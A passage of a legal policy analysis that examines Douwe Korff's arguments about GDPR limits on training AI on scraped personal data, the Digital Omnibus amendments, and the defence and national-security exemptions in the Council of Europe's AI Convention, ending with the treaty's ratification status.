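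He then applied this to scraping, which almost inevitably collects some sensitive data. The EU Court of Justice had held in a 2023 case against Meta, Facebook's owner, that if a company collects a mass of data it cannot separate, a single sensitive item makes the whole set sensitive. Filtering out the sensitive items later does not help, because collecting data already counts as using them under the GDPR. It also does not matter whether the developer wanted the information, because data are sensitive if somebody could infer a protected characteristic from them.

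That left developers with few options. Korff listed consent, necessity for a contract, and the exception for data made public. Including contracts seems to be a slip in what he called a "quick immediate response". The clause he cites concerns employment and social-security law, and Article 9 has no exception for contracts, so correcting the slip strengthens his case.

The Court reads the exception for public data narrowly. Clicking "Like" makes a user's choice public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show it to everyone. Four days before the draft guidelines, the Court ruled on the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public discussion in Vienna. The Court said he might have made that fact public, but this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation. Korff infers that being open about a fact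 does not entitle anyone to train AI on it. That goes further than the ruling, because the exception does lift the ban for data a person has made public.

The same ruling barred Meta from combining all the data it held for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. Korff would apply that principle to commercial AI training. The Belgian and French regulators had treated training as a separate purpose that legitimate interest could justify, an approach he called "disingenuous". Together, his arguments would make most commercial training on scraped personal data unlawful. They follow the wording of the GDPR closely, but regulators and courts have hesitated to go so far. In a December opinion, the EDPB (2024) accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training and suggested measures to limit the harm, though it did not examine sensitive data. In May 2025 a German appeal court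 in Cologne refused to stop Meta training AI on its users' public posts.

### The 2026 paper

Korff returned to the subject in October 2026 with a 78-page paper, *The (ab)use of personal and supposedly anonymised data to train AI models*. Lawgent, a Swedish law firm that sells compliance advice on such questions, commissioned it. The firm's summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), gives four conclusions as Korff formulated them but omits his reasoning. The first is that the GDPR, as the Court interprets it, already sets strict limits on automated decisions. The others concern gaps in the AI Act and the threat from the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital laws.

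One gap comes from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained software, and a system is the product built around it, such as a program for ranking job applicants. Article 10's rules on training data quality apply to high-risk systems. The developer of a general-purpose model has lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Someone's medical history can therefore enter a model long before anyone builds a high-risk product that has to meet Article 10.

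Korff also sees no justification for exempting research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 2 exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research. It also exempts most development work on commercial ones until their release, but not tests in real-world conditions. The official reason is to protect innovation and scientific freedom. Product-safety laws normally apply only when something goes on sale, so the exemption has a more ordinary explanation than Korff allows. Unlike an unfinished household appliance, an AI system may do harm before release, because training may intrude on the privacy of everyone in the data. But the GDPR covers that intrusion, and the Act leaves the GDPR in force.

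Korff's objection to Article 10 is harder to defend. The Article lets makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, and requires them to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Korff argues that this weakens the rules on sensitive data, and the rule against reusing data for a new purpose, where people need them most. Yet he had himself proposed that authorities constantly check the outcomes of air passenger screening for each group. Checking whether a system treats an ethnic minority unfairly requires some information on who belongs to that minority. The stronger version of his objection is that an exception for testing can grow into a general permission to use sensitive data.

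### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. On 7 May 2026, negotiators reached a deal on its changes to the AI Act, and Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The changes, in force since July, postponed deadlines in the Act and amended the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias.

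The data-protection part alarms Korff. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would often not cover pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. It also proposed a new Article 88c, which would let developers rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. A further exception, for sensitive data left in training sets despite efforts to avoid it, would have removed much of the obstacle Korff described in 2024.

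Supporters of easier access to data have a serious argument, because a developer cannot ask permission from everyone mentioned on the web, and a model trained only on the data of people who agreed might serve everyone else badly. Training is also usually meant to find patterns across millions of texts rather than to learn about any one person. *AI at Risk in the EU* blames much of Europe's difficulty on how authorities apply the GDPR, and argues that this and the EU's stream of new regulation make innovation very hard. In February 2026, the EU's two data-protection bodies supported a legitimate-interest rule for AI, provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). These points are a better justification for a clear rule on training than for a narrower definition of personal data, which would also remove protection in fields that have nothing to do with AI.

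In March, governments' draft dropped the new definition of personal data and the changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, governments also opposed Article 88c, the training rule, but the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October restored it as Article 88bis. That position kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on pseudonymisation. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition but warns of continuing attempts to revive it, which he thinks would violate the Charter. He also objects that other ideas under discussion would weaken people's rights to information, review and an effective remedy.

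KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) observes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88bis would settle a disputed practice. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group Schrems founded, calls the article "digital expropriation" and contends that companies' interests would automatically prevail. That claim seems overstated, because the article refers to the existing GDPR provision, which requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights. Individuals could also still object, although this is of little use to people who don't know that a developer has their data.

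*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, but noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and expect to settle their position in February 2027. The final negotiations cannot begin before then, so as of December 2026 the GDPR's existing rules still govern AI training.

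## Korff's objections to the Council of Europe's AI Convention

*Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022), written for ECNL in October 2022, also covered the AI Convention, which the Council of Europe was still drafting. Governments could answer Korff's objections to the AI Act by saying that the EU has no power over espionage. That kind of argument carries less weight at the Council of Europe, whose court in Strasbourg has ruled on cases involving spies and soldiers for decades. The negotiating committee kept its first draft confidential, so Korff relied on leaks, which suggested that the draft exempted national defence but allowed exceptions for national security only under stated conditions.

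The leaks were accurate. The draft became public in January 2023 through *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Statewatch, a British group that monitors civil liberties. Article 4(2) of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". Article 8 listed national security among the grounds on which a law could restrict people's procedural rights where this was necessary and proportionate. Those rights included human review of decisions and an explanation that gave the person "an effective possibility of challenging" the result, which is close to what Korff wanted from a ban on unexplainable AI. Article 8 did not allow restrictions on the draft's other duties, such as risk assessment, so intelligence services would have had to meet those like any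 other public body.

The Dutch organisation ALLAI warned in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the grounds in Article 8 were wide enough to undermine the procedural rights completely. Korff, however, objected mainly to the defence exemption.

### Does the Statute require a defence exemption?

The drafters left defence out because Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's 1949 founding treaty, places national defence outside its scope. Korff replied that the organisation's own treaties are inconsistent with that reading.

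Korff began with the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no exemption for defence. Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its obligations in wartime, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and never the ban on torture. Article 15 would be unnecessary if the European Convention did not apply in war.

The Strasbourg court has also ruled on killings by armed forces. In *Isayeva v Russia* (2005), one of Korff's examples, Russian aircraft dropped heavy bombs on a Chechen village while civilians were trying to leave, killing the applicant's son and three nieces. Russia had not invoked Article 15, so the court applied its ordinary standards and found a violation of the right to life. The court has been less consistent about wars between states. In 2021 it held that the active fighting in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia fell outside Russia's jurisdiction under the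 European Convention. In July 2025, however, it held Russia responsible for military attacks in Ukraine, so Korff's premise is better supported now than when he wrote.

Korff checked 25 Council of Europe treaties for military exemptions and found only one, in the convention on preventing terrorism. That convention excludes the activities of armed forces because other international law, chiefly the law of armed conflict, already governs them, and not on the basis of the Council's Statute.

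Korff concluded that if Article 1(d) compels the drafters to exempt defence, then no Council of Europe treaty can cover defence, and the Strasbourg court has been exceeding its powers for years. Otherwise, he argued, the exemption is a political decision and needs a better justification.

A month earlier, the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation of judges and lawyers, had made much the same objection in its comments on the draft. It accepted that the Council of Europe has no competence over defence but, also citing Article 15, denied that this puts defence beyond Council of Europe human-rights law. It asked the committee to delete the exemption. ALLAI, by contrast, accepted the exemption as a consequence of the Council of Europe's mandate and asked only for a shared commitment to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons.

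The strongest answer to Korff is that limiting what a new treaty covers leaves older treaties intact. The Council of Europe's Secretariat took this position in a 2022 outline of the planned convention, and Article 9 of the draft supported it by stating that nothing in the new treaty would limit existing human rights. On this view, an army that used AI to choose bombing targets would still be accountable to the European Court of Human Rights for unlawful deaths, and the exemption would free it only from the new treaty's duties.

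This removes the concern that the exemption would take defence outside the European Convention on Human Rights. It does not show that the Statute requires the exemption, and it supports Korff's case because it depends on a Council of Europe treaty being able to bind armies. The draft's preamble also described its purpose as filling "any legal gaps" that AI creates in existing human-rights treaties. If those treaties have gaps, leaving soldiers and their victims to rely on them does not fill the gaps.

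Exempting everything "related to" defence is hard to justify, because that could include software for recruiting soldiers or processing their pensions. The drafters could have argued that rules on the design and testing of AI would affect how armies develop weapons, whereas a treaty protecting everyone's right to life affects armies only incidentally. That difference of degree would justify special treatment for some military systems, but not such a broad exemption. The Council of Europe drew a finer distinction in the 2018 update of its data-protection convention, which covers defence but lists it among the grounds for exceptions.

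Governments were also unsure where the boundary lay. Japan, an observer, asked how "national defense" differed from the broader "national security". It doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, since the same technology can serve both purposes.

### From the draft to the final text

For a while, the negotiations did not move towards a national-security exemption. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January, kept the defence clause but no longer mentioned national security. It let states restrict procedural rights only for "a legitimate public interest", again subject to necessity and proportionality. But by August, ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), written with the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned that negotiators were considering excluding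 national security as well.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius that September. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's Statute. The final text kept the defence exemption Korff had attacked and turned the conditional exception for national security into a second exemption.

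A state may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, but the treaty cannot cover its defence activities. The option to include intelligence services probably makes little difference in the EU. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes EU governments' decision to sign the treaty, under which the EU will implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The AI Act also exempts national security.

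The treaty's exemption is also looser than the AI Act's, which applies only to systems used exclusively for exempt purposes. Article 3(2) exempts activities "related to" national security without defining the term. According to the Explanatory Report, the negotiators' guide to interpreting the treaty, the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption".

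The Explanatory Report limits the treaty's national security exemption. If an AI system has both national security and other uses, the treaty covers the other uses. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. This gives Korff part of what he wanted on policing, but it depends on a distinction between police and intelligence work that he had told the House of Lords was blurring.

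### What the human-rights clause preserves

Article 3(2) lets states leave national-security activities out of the Convention, but "with the understanding that" they conduct those activities consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report adds that when such activities interfere with human rights, they must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate.

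For the Council of Europe's members, this preserves the European Convention on Human Rights. If a security service uses software to rate journalists as risks, the journalists can still complain in Strasbourg that it has violated their privacy. But they lose the AI Convention's more specific protections, such as its duties to assess a system's risks and to give people enough information to contest a decision. Without that information, they may never learn that the software exists, and so may not know that they have grounds to complain.

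The clause preserves less outside Europe, because the United States, Canada and Japan are not subject to the Strasbourg court, and the US government rejects Korff's view that human-rights treaties protect people abroad. The words "with the understanding that" are also ambiguous. They could set a condition, so that a service that violated human rights would lose the exemption, or merely record what the signatories expect of one another. The treaty has no court to settle the question, only a conference of its member governments.

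### Companies and research

The zero draft applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch described it as limited to the public sector, which seems to be a misreading. Stoyanova traces the retreat from the zero draft's wording to the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2023.

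Under the final Article 3(1), states must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", and each state declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, these can include voluntary measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act.

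The final text also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The zero draft had expressly applied some of its principles to research. The exemption resembles the one in the AI Act that Korff criticised in 2026, but the treaty may cover more tests, because its exception is not limited to real-world testing and could also include a laboratory test that exposed people's medical records.

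Responsibility for these changes is hard to establish. Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, attributed the exclusion of campaigners from the drafting sessions to a US request, and many people have blamed the United States for weakening the text. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for governments' positions and learned in April 2025 that they were not public. The EU also had reason to want a national-security exemption, because it was negotiating one in the AI Act at the same time and wanted the two texts to be consistent.

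### Reactions to the treaty

Korff does not appear to have published an analysis of the final treaty. His argument about the Statute applies unchanged to Article 3(4), but not to Article 3(2), because the Statute has no provision on national security. The negotiators therefore had even less legal reason to exempt intelligence work than to exempt defence.

Others made similar criticisms. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted in SecurityWeek, objected to the national security exemption and the lighter treatment of companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report from the Global Public Policy Institute, expects both to limit the treaty's effect. In March 2024, shortly before the negotiations ended, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the provisions were so general and declaratory that states would apply them differently.

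The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which brings together members of national parliaments, was more favourable and "warmly welcomes" the text in its opinion on the draft. However, PACE had earlier called for a binding instrument "addressed to all stakeholders". The treaty falls short of that because it lets governments rely on voluntary measures for companies.

Stoyanova offers the most careful defence of the treaty. After reviewing the drafts, she confirms that negotiators lowered the level of protection by replacing several individual rights in the zero draft, including a right to human review, with more general duties on states. She argues, however, that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak. The treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights, and its principles, such as transparency, accountability and oversight, could help courts decide what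 human-rights law requires of AI. The Strasbourg court regularly uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

That offers a way around the exemptions. A judge deciding whether an intelligence service's software violated someone's privacy could draw on the treaty's transparency principle, even though the treaty does not bind the service. The government would reply that states deliberately chose not to apply the principle to national security, and the court might well agree. But the court has long required safeguards against secret surveillance.

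### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force, so none of this has had legal effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states.

Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June. Other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. The EU signed for its 27 Member States, none of which signed separately. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. As of December 2026, the treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.
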